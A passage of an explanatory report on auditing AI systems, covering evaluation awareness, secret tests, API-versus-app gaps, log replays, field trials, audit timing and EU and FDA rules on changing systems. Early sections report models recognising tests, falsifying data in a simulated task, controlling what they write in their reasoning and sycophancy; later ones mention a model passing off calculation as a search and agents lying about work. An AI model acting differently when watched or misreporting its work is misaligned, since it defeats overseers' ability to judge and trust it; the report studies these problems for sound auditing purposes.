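The researchers also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two models reported lower confidence to Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of cases, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field."

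The study measured mostly what models said about themselves and how they graded text, not how they acted in a high-stakes task. The researchers scaled up only the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Several tasks that were more objective had shown none, so the effect is probably less widespread than the main results suggest. A sensible precaution is to run tests from accounts with ordinary names and repeat a sample of them under the auditor's real name.

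#### Assessors who could not reach a conclusion

Evaluation awareness has already prevented an outside assessor from reaching a verdict. In early 2026, Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Apollo received one version on January 24 and another on January 26, according to the model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. It found no extreme misbehaviour but many signs that the model recognised the tests, and believed that it could not learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo says it "declined to provide any formal assessment". In May, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen.

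The same problem limited Apollo Research's work on GPT-6 Astra in the summer. In one test, the model helped with simulated research on AI welfare and had an opportunity to falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

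OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that conclusion in its own system card. More time might have helped in both cases, since an assessor who finds that a model recognises the tests needs days or weeks to build better ones. Apollo Research (2026) also argues that assessors need white-box access to deal with this problem.

#### The case that the effects are small

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that recognising a test was only weakly linked to acting on it in open models. In the Transluce study, the average changes were around one percentage point, and well-known people got outright refusals about as often as anyone else. Fable 5.1 took its shortcut about as often with the warning as without it.

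OpenAI replayed about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found 53% fewer serious problems with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI left out every case in which either model had mentioned being tested, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement. Awareness that the models left out of their written reasoning could still explain it, and OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there.

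The small average effects are reassuring for an audit of accuracy or of fairness between groups, because one point seldom changes the conclusion. They are much less reassuring for an audit of deception or sabotage, which looks for rare behaviour with serious consequences. A model that misbehaves only when its input doesn't look like a test could have excellent averages. The result for Fable 5.2 also suggests that a small effect in one model is poor evidence that the effect will be small in the next.

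The best response is to measure the effect each time. The auditor runs the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one as realistic as possible, and publishes both rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, it is safer to treat the worse one as the finding until someone can explain the difference. If the model recognises even the realistic version as a test, the auditor may have to report that the result was inconclusive. Some auditors also want to sample real interactions, which the model has no reason to regard as a test.

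### The price of secrecy

Most of these defences require the auditor to keep something secret, which makes the audit harder to check. If nobody else can see the questions, other researchers can't repeat the test or find wrong answers in the marking scheme. Replacing the questions also makes results hard to compare. A model that scored 80% last year and 85% this year may have improved, or the new questions may be easier.

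Secret tests can also be unfair to the company. A developer that isn't allowed to see the questions it failed can't argue that they were ambiguous or irrelevant, and can't easily fix the fault. It might also suspect the auditor of choosing cases that make it look bad. Godinot and colleagues draw their sample at random partly because a company is more likely to accept a random sample than one the auditor picked.

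Auditors can reduce these costs without giving the test away:

- Publish the method, the scoring rules and some examples in advance, so that the company knows what standard it has to meet.
- Publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before the test. The company can later confirm that the auditor didn't replace them after seeing the answers.
- Keep some questions the same from one round to the next, to show whether the new ones are harder. These are also the questions that the company has had the most time to prepare for.
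- Let a second auditor, bound by the same confidentiality, review the full test and hear the company's objections.
- Release the old questions once they are out of use, together with the answers.

Some questions should stay secret even then. A test of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous information. For such a test, the second auditor's review may be the only outside check.

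## Checking behaviour in real use

An auditor can rule out every kind of gaming and still be wrong about how a system affects its users. Suppose a health chatbot correctly answers 95% of a secret set of medical exam questions, and nobody has tampered with the test. The auditor still hasn't checked what happens when patients use the chatbot, because they leave out symptoms, read half the answer and decide for themselves whether to call an ambulance.

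In measurement theory, a test has construct validity if it measures what the auditor wants to know, and ecological validity if its conditions resemble real use. Some researchers treat ecological validity as one part of construct validity. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. Using real patients' messages makes the conditions realistic, but scoring the answers by how much the patients liked them doesn't measure danger. Counting the dangerous answers would measure it, but the conditions would be unrealistic if the auditor gave the chatbot tidy case notes.

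Many public tests have these weaknesses, and an auditor who uses one inherits them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. One example in the review is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do harder arithmetic.

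### The model is not the whole product

Auditors often test a language model through its API, which lets other software send it text and receive its replies. Most customers instead use an app, which may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and a memory of earlier chats.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the app. They submitted each question to both within seconds, opened a fresh chat every time, and switched off memory and, where they could, web search. All seven systems were less accurate in the app, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The apps also gave less consistent results when the researchers repeated a question.

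Some of the individual gaps were much larger. On a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with the user whichever way a story is told, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse in its app than through the API. On a test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by five points through the API but came slightly behind it in the app. A customer who used API scores to choose between them for use in the app could pick the wrong one.

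The researchers tried to imitate the app by adding publicly circulating versions of its hidden instructions to each API request, but the average size of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These averages ignore the direction of each gap and cover only five systems. Changing the settings that control randomness and the amount of reasoning didn't reliably narrow the gap either.

The companies don't disclose exactly which model version the app uses, so different models may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, customers get the app's answers, so an audit of a product should test the product itself, even if the auditor also uses the API for most of the questions.

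### Users ask differently from testers

Testers tend to write complete, clear questions about the risk they have in mind, while real users often write very little. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older versions of ChatGPT. About 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

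Wording can change the result too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research on sycophancy by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which users' phrasing substantially changed the model's behaviour. An auditor who writes every question in the same careful style measures only how the model responds to that style.

Testers also choose difficult subjects on purpose, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 questions about self-harm and gets 20 dangerous answers, a rate of 2%. If one real conversation in 1,000 concerns self-harm, the rate across all conversations is 0.02 × 0.001, or 2 in 100,000. But usually only the company knows how often the subject comes up. Even with that figure, the 2% may be wrong for a teenager who hints at self-harm instead of naming it.

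### People act on the answer in their own way

The clearest evidence of this gap comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 1,298 adults in Britain. Participants had to imagine that they had the symptoms in a written scenario, name the medical conditions that might be relevant, and choose what to do on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

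Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

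The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without the models | More often than people using them | About as often as people using them |

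Given the full scenario, each model named a relevant condition at least 90% of the time, but a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left important information out of their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

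About half of the remaining knowledge was lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and 39% of the conditions they listed were correct, barely better than picking at random.

Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human participants, would have predicted this. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than real people, and whether they named the right conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to whether real people did.

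The participants weren't ill, and someone in pain might pay more attention or panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms the user left out. An auditor therefore can't use the experiment to determine how well people would do with a current chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that a trial can establish what caused a difference without supporting any conclusion about other versions of the system.

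Repeating the experiment with a new model wouldn't be very expensive for a company that plans to offer medical advice to millions of people. The participants received £2.25 each, or about £3,000 altogether, although the doctors' and researchers' time must have cost far more.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, although the AI alone outperformed them in both cases. New York's bias audits also miss how people use AI, because they test hiring software separately from the recruiters who act on its scores.

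### Rare harms do not appear in small tests

The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate after *n* clean random tests matters most for a product with many users. The limit is the rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. For 10,000 conversations without a failure:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0003

For a chatbot with 100 million uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 30,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 30,000.

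| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To show by random testing that the chatbot fails no more than once a day, the auditor would need to test it on as many prompts as the public sends in three days.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. With this many conversations, a language model usually does the grading. If it catches only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000, or 60,000 a day. An auditor should therefore plant some known failures among the conversations and report how many the grader finds.

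Whether 30,000 failures a day are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. A wrong drug dose could kill someone, which is far worse than the annoyance of a wrong film release date. "No failures in 10,000 tests" sounds equally good in both cases, so it helps to also report the highest plausible number of failures a day.

### Reviewing usage logs

Watching real use can close some of these gaps, but every method has a price:

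| Method | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing usage logs | Users' privacy, and reliance on the company | What people did after the conversation |
| Test accounts | Slow work that may break the terms of service | How the product treats long-standing users |
| Data donated by users | Finding volunteers and protecting their privacy | People who would never volunteer |
| Incident reports | Staff to check each report | Harm that nobody notices, and how common it is |
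| Field trials | Months of work, often with the company's help | Other periods and other versions |
| Access under Article 40 | Applications, delays and secure storage | Systems outside the law |

Usage logs are the most direct record of what people ask and what the system answers. Companies can also use them to test a model before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer from each, has the new model write a replacement, and counts the faults in the replacements.

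OpenAI applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that could identify users. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered forecasts for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in advance and later compared them with what happened. Across this model and several earlier ones, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, OpenAI might have predicted 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

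The method can't measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a fault could occur 500 times a day without showing up reliably. OpenAI recommends using replays alongside tests that deliberately search for rare, severe failures.

Replaying the work of AI agents is harder because an agent's next step depends on the files and websites it finds, and a new model could do damage if it acted on live ones. OpenAI had another model imitate the agent's tools. When that model had enough information about the original setting, a model trying to tell replays from real sessions did little better than guessing.

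Outside auditors can't do any of this without the logs, which contain some of the most private things people write. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and these people may differ from other users. Logs also leave out what people do after the last message, so a log of the medical experiment would have shown good suggestions in most conversations but not how often people ignored them.

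### Test accounts and donated data

An auditor with a test account can see the product as a customer would, without the company's cooperation, but testing this way can be slow. In the study of chatbot apps, Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services or triggering their bot defences. At that rate, 10,000 questions take more than eight days. To keep the work manageable, they shortened six of their nine benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858.

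An invited auditor's contract can permit automated questions, but independent researchers who send them risk breaking the company's terms of service. Tests in a new account also miss the effects of a user's history. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made it more sycophantic.

Users can supply that history by donating their own chats. CSMaP (2024), a research centre at New York University, reports that many academics turned to donations and web scraping after social media companies closed or restricted their data feeds. WildChat is also a donated collection. In 2023 and 2024, its creators offered free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

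Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, checked whether outsiders could use WildChat in place of private logs. They had recent models answer the old conversations and compared the fault rates with those in OpenAI's real traffic. For three recent models, the predicted rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but not to decide whether a company has met a limit of, say, 1 in 10,000.

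Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for faults connected with agents, such as a model lying about the work it has done, than for other faults. This is probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. An auditor of agents would need newer donations, and people may be less willing to donate sessions in which an agent handled their employer's files. Only OpenAI could run this comparison, because only it had the real traffic. Other companies could help outside auditors considerably by publishing the same comparison.

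### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal a failure that no tester thought of, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows what share of cases people report. If an auditor receives 40 reports of a chatbot giving dangerous drug advice, there may have been 50 cases or 50,000. If the number of reports rises to 80, the chatbot may have got worse, more people may have used it, or a newspaper story may have prompted more people to report.

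People can report only the harm they recognise. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to rest, the patient may never connect the delay in getting care with what happened later. Reports therefore work best as leads for the auditor, who reproduces the failure, then searches the logs or runs new tests to find out how common it is. As with the complaints about hiring tools in New York, a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

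### Field trials and the Facebook election study

A field trial changes something for a random group of real users and compares them with everyone else. It can show cause and effect, which logs and incident reports usually can't, but only for the outcome the researchers chose to measure.

In 2025 OpenAI tried an update of GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's other tests mostly looked good too, so it released the update, but the model proved to be sycophantic. OpenAI wrote afterwards that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Because the trial involved real people using the real product, it had excellent ecological validity, but its construct validity was poor because people may enjoy flattery that is bad for them. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was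 trusting the trial and the automated tests over these testers.

A trial can also mislead because the system changes during the trial. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram under unusually good terms. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text.

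In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook users a feed that showed the newest posts first, while everyone else in the study kept the feed that Facebook's algorithm arranged. Between September 24 and December 23, 2020, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithm's feed. When the first results came out, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation.

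But Meta had made 63 temporary changes around the election, many of them meant to stop false claims of voter fraud from spreading. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) analysed other Facebook data and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9%. One figure can't be subtracted from the other, because the studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and covered different dates.

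The public knows little about most of the 63 changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, based on a leaked congressional memo. Facebook switched off one measure against voter fraud claims on November 30 and several others in December, so the experiment probably compared the simple feed with several versions of the algorithm.

#### Meta's reply

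Godinot and colleagues say the algorithm changed without notice. Meta disputes this. *Is big tech harming society?* (Graham, 2024) reports that Meta told *Science*, which had published the experiment, that it made the changes clear to the researchers at the time and that it stood by Clegg's statements. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, gave a less definite account in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, saying that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

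Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the simple feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, saw no need for a correction but published an editorial to tell readers about the problem.

Nobody has shown that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, and the election gave the company an obvious reason to change it. The random assignment was sound, so the difference between the groups was probably real for those three months. The mistake was treating this difference as a finding about Facebook's normal algorithm. The academics controlled the paper's text, but that didn't prevent the mistake, and readers couldn't have known how much the algorithm had changed.

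An auditor who runs a field trial should get a dated list of every change to the system, analyse the periods before and after each major change separately, and state the dates in the conclusion. Testing a specific feature also helps. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that many studies produce only broad averages, such as the effect of leaving a platform altogether, which don't show regulators what to fix.

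### Researcher access under Article 40

The Facebook researchers worked by invitation. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead lets approved researchers demand unpublished data from the large platforms and search engines that the Act requires to have yearly audits. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. A national regulator approves each request, and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. A platform can ask for changes to a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. A separate rule covers data anyone can already see on the platform, such as public posts.

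Bagchi and colleagues think the law could make independent audits of social media possible if regulators enforce it properly. But a legal right to data doesn't guarantee that the data will be good. Godinot and colleagues list cases in which companies delayed promised data, failed to provide data or supplied files with errors that undermined published research. Data provided under Article 40 may also not match what users see, according to Wang and colleagues, who cite a 2026 audit of data from Meta and TikTok. Researchers can check for this by comparing the official data with data donated by users or collected through a test account.

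Article 40 covers data, so it doesn't allow researchers to run experiments on a platform or require the company to keep its algorithm fixed. It also doesn't apply to a hospital's risk program or an employer's hiring tool, so auditors of those systems still depend on a contract or some other law.

### Sampling real use or designing tests

Some models recognise tests and behave differently in them, so evidence from real use is more attractive. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors can't rely on test environments alone and must find a way to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt of Transluce was not convinced that having people review random interactions would solve the problem, because it "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

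Chiodo worries that a model may behave well only during an examination. Steinhardt's concern is delay, because a new fault has already affected someone by the time it appears in a sample of real use. A rare fault may affect thousands of people before a reviewer sees it.

OpenAI's replays address part of Steinhardt's objection, because they test a new model on real conversations before release. GPT-5.2 classified real conversations as tests 5.4% of the time and replayed ones 5.1% of the time, but it almost always classified traditional tests correctly. Replays can also reveal faults that the older model's conversations didn't contain. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI says replays would have revealed this before release.

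But a replay can only use situations that have already occurred. If a company gives its chatbot access to customers' bank accounts for the first time, it has no old conversations in which the chatbot could have emptied an account. Someone has to imagine that situation, build a test for it and deal with the risk that the model detects the test.

Whether an auditor relies on samples of real use or on invented tests should depend on the harm. For a customer service chatbot, whose mistakes are mostly small and frequent, an auditor will usually learn more from a sample of real use. When one failure could be irreversible, as with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, an auditor needs invented tests because it would be too late to act once the failure appeared in the logs.

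## Keeping the audit valid as the system changes: how often and when to repeat it

Facebook's feed changed while academics were still experimenting on it. Most AI systems also change after an audit ends, so a sound report can describe a version that nobody uses any more.

Many software teams use agile development. They make a small change, test it, release it to users within days or weeks, and use what they learn to plan the next one. Some teams practise continuous release, where each change goes out as soon as it passes the company's automated tests. Users get fixes quickly, but an auditor may never have a finished version to examine.

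### What can change between releases

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, distinguishes changes to the model, to the system around it, to its safeguards and to the way people oversee it. The data a system draws on and the people who use it can change as well:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | A vendor retrains its hiring tool on the past year's applications |
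| Instructions | A company rewrites the hidden text that tells its chatbot how to behave |
| Tools | A chatbot that could only answer questions can now send emails |
| Safeguards | A developer loosens a filter that blocked too many harmless questions |
| Data | A hospital adds a new list of drugs to the files its chatbot searches |
| Users | Teenagers start using a chatbot that the company tested on adults |

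Of these six, only retraining alters the model's weights, so an auditor who checked only that the weights were the same would miss the other five. Customers can also change a system. In one of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department lowers its shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. That could change the impact ratio without any change to the code.

A change to one system can also make another less reliable. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one program rates each patient's risk before surgery. Another program monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that rating to set its alarm, with a looser threshold for low-risk patients so that nurses get fewer false alarms. The vendor of the first program then recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The ratings no longer mean quite what they did, so the ward alarm may go off too late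 for some patients. An audit of the ward program done before the change would still describe the version in use, but its conclusion could be wrong.

### Release rates and testing time

By early September 2026, Google had shipped four models in 106 days in its Flash line of fast, cheap models, the fourth three weeks after the third, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). The pace then increased. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

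Release dates also slip. Google's chief executive said the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but Fortune reported in September that it was still not out. An auditor who had reserved a team for June would have had nothing to test, and might have had nobody free when the model was ready.

Outside testers have had very little time before some launches. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and received a new version of Claude Opus 4.6 partway through its tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommended 20 working days or more for major advances. A team that spent that long on each of Google's four models, one after another, would need at least 16 weeks, more than twice the time Google took to release them. A cheaper version of a model that auditors already know may not need as much work, but someone has to examine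 it to find out.

### How quickly a conclusion expires

Suppose a company updates its chatbot every two weeks. An auditor starts work on the day of one release and takes six weeks. By the day of the report, the chatbot is three versions ahead of the one the report describes.

Most of those updates may be harmless. What matters is whether any of them was a material change, meaning one large enough that the audit's conclusion may no longer hold. If each release has a chance *p* of being material, independently of the others, the chance of at least one material change in *n* releases is:

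1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, the chance is 14% (1 − 0.95³) on the day of the report and 74% (1 − 0.95²⁶) after 26 releases.

| Chance that one release is material | After 3 releases | After 13 releases | After 26 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 49% | 74% |
| 20% | 49% | 95% | 99.7% |

The answer depends heavily on *p*, which nobody can measure properly until auditors agree on what counts as material. According to Brundage and colleagues, financial auditors have established thresholds for this, but auditors of frontier AI don't yet agree.

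Repeating the audit more often helps, but less than one might hope. With *p* at 5% and six weeks for each audit, the latest report would be open to doubt for this much of the time:

| How often the auditor repeats the audit | Average chance that a material change has overtaken the latest report |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 51% |
| Twice a year | 36% |
| Four times a year | 25% |
| Without a break | 18% |

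Four audits a year cost about four times as much as one but only halve the problem. Even continuous auditing can't reduce it below 18%, because each report is already six weeks old when it appears. A quick check of what has changed since the last audit would often be worth more than another full audit.

### Ways to decide when to repeat an audit

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | How a company can avoid it |
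|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Slow changes in staff, records and procedures | Anything that happens between audits | Predictable: one full audit each time | Save risky changes until just after the audit |
| A check before each release | Faults that tests can reveal before users meet them | Problems that appear only in use | High, since every release has to wait | Call the release a minor update or an experiment |
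| A check after each material change | Large changes, soon after they happen | Small changes that add up | Low in quiet periods, but hard to budget for | Decide that the change wasn't material |
| Continuous auditing | Sudden shifts in whatever the checks measure | Problems for which nobody wrote a check | High at first, then low for each check | Tune the system to the checks |
| An audit of the development process | Careless testing and approval in many releases | A fault that gets through a sound process | One audit covers many releases | Write a good procedure and skip it under pressure |

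A fixed schedule, such as the yearly deadline in New York's hiring law, is the easiest rule to enforce because anyone can check whether a report is more than a year old.

Brundage and colleagues propose combining several methods and timing each one to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's safety culture and security once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated checks for things that change quickly, such as API behaviour. Embedded evaluators could make the reviews of training runs, releases and incidents easier, since they may hear about a change before it reaches users.

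They also propose "live certification". Each certificate would list what it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company offers the model to users, and would say which changes are material. A material change would automatically suspend the certificate until an auditor had reviewed the change. Aviation has a similar rule, which requires an organisation to apply for an amendment to its certificate if a change means that it no longer meets the requirements.

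Live certification works only if somebody reports the change. Suppose the company recognises and reports 80% of its material changes. With *p* at 5%, each release then has a 1% chance of being an unreported material change, and the chance of at least one in a year is 23% (first row of the expiry table). An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing the company's reports with its software change log, which records each alteration and who approved it.

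#### False alarms

Automated checks can find changes that nobody reported, but running many of them also produces many false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent checks on every release and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, then 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of harmless releases will set off at least one. Over 26 releases, the auditor would have about 26 false alarms to investigate and might start to ignore them. Cutting each check's false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the 64% to 2%, but the checks would then miss more of the small changes that matter.

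#### Auditing the process

Auditors can't keep up with every model, which is one reason to audit how a company develops AI. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes auditing as necessarily slow and methodical, whereas AI development is usually fast. It argues that companies should slow down where the stakes are high, and presents an internal audit that follows a product through the stages of its development.

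For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi observed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics audit. They found that the main difficulties were familiar management problems: getting decentralised units to follow the same standards, deciding what the audit covered and measuring whether it had achieved anything. The study predates ChatGPT, but a company that can't list its AI systems will have the same trouble today, however good its automated tests are.

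The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also tried assessing the developer. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, its Software Pre-Certification Program offered faster product reviews to developers that demonstrated "organizational excellence". The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that a permanent scheme would need new legislation. Assessing the developer is attractive when a company releases software every two weeks. But an excellent developer can still release a bad model, so an audit of the process also needs to test a few releases, which the auditor should pick at random.

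### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's version of a material change is a "substantial modification". The Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets those requirements. A substantial modification legally makes it a new system, which needs a new assessment.

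Schnurr explains that a change to a system already on the market is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment.
2. It affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, or it changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Whoever makes the change becomes the provider. An employer that rebuilds a vendor's tool could therefore take on duties it had expected the vendor to carry. Under general EU guidance on product rules, however, a company need not repeat tests of anything the change didn't affect.

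#### A retailer's hiring tool

In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys software that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification, because the software's purpose, data and functions have all changed and nobody has assessed the result.

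The answer is much less clear if the retailer or the vendor makes only one change:

| Change | Why it might matter |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | The tool now ranks people for work on which nobody assessed it |
| It retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist, with the same code and training data |
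| The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool | Accuracy may change considerably |

The European Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines. Schnurr wants them to include criteria, a list of kinds of change that can affect risk, and examples of changes that are and aren't substantial. Examples would be especially useful for vendors that update their software every few weeks and can't ask a lawyer about each release. Schnurr's paper appeared in a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's contents.

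#### Ways around the rule

A provider can avoid many reassessments by describing a wide range of future changes in its first assessment. The Act explicitly allows this for systems that continue to learn after release, as long as the changes stay within the limits that the provider assessed. But as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, it does not specify how detailed the description has to be. An auditor can check changes against a description such as "We may retrain the model each quarter on applications for the same jobs, if every group's impact ratio stays above 0.8", whereas "We may retrain the model on new applications" could cover almost anything.

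It is also unclear whether field trials, in which some users get a new version before the rest, count as releases. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a separate, regulated route for such tests, but Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. Developers would face a heavy burden if regulators treated every trial as a release, but if no trial counted as one, a company could give a new version to millions of people by describing it as research.

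A new assessment does not necessarily mean a new outside audit. Among the uses the Act lists by name, such as hiring and education, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. The vendor of a hiring tool will normally decide for itself whether a change is substantial and, if so, carry out the new assessment itself.

#### The dates as they now stand

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

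Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Vendors may keep selling new copies as long as the design stays the same. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they have changed.

This exemption protects companies from having to rebuild old products, but it also rewards them for leaving those products alone. A vendor that launches a biased hiring tool in November 2027 and never improves it can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. If the vendor significantly changes the design in 2028 to reduce the bias, it must meet all of them. The exemption matters less for a chatbot with 26 releases a year, since one of them will probably include a significant change before long, but the vendor will have a reason to argue that none did.

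### Change control plans for medical devices in the United States

The FDA lets makers of medical devices get approval for a range of future changes when they first apply to sell a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes what such a plan should contain for devices that use AI:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the method for developing, testing and introducing each one;
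- an assessment of their effects, including benefits and risks.

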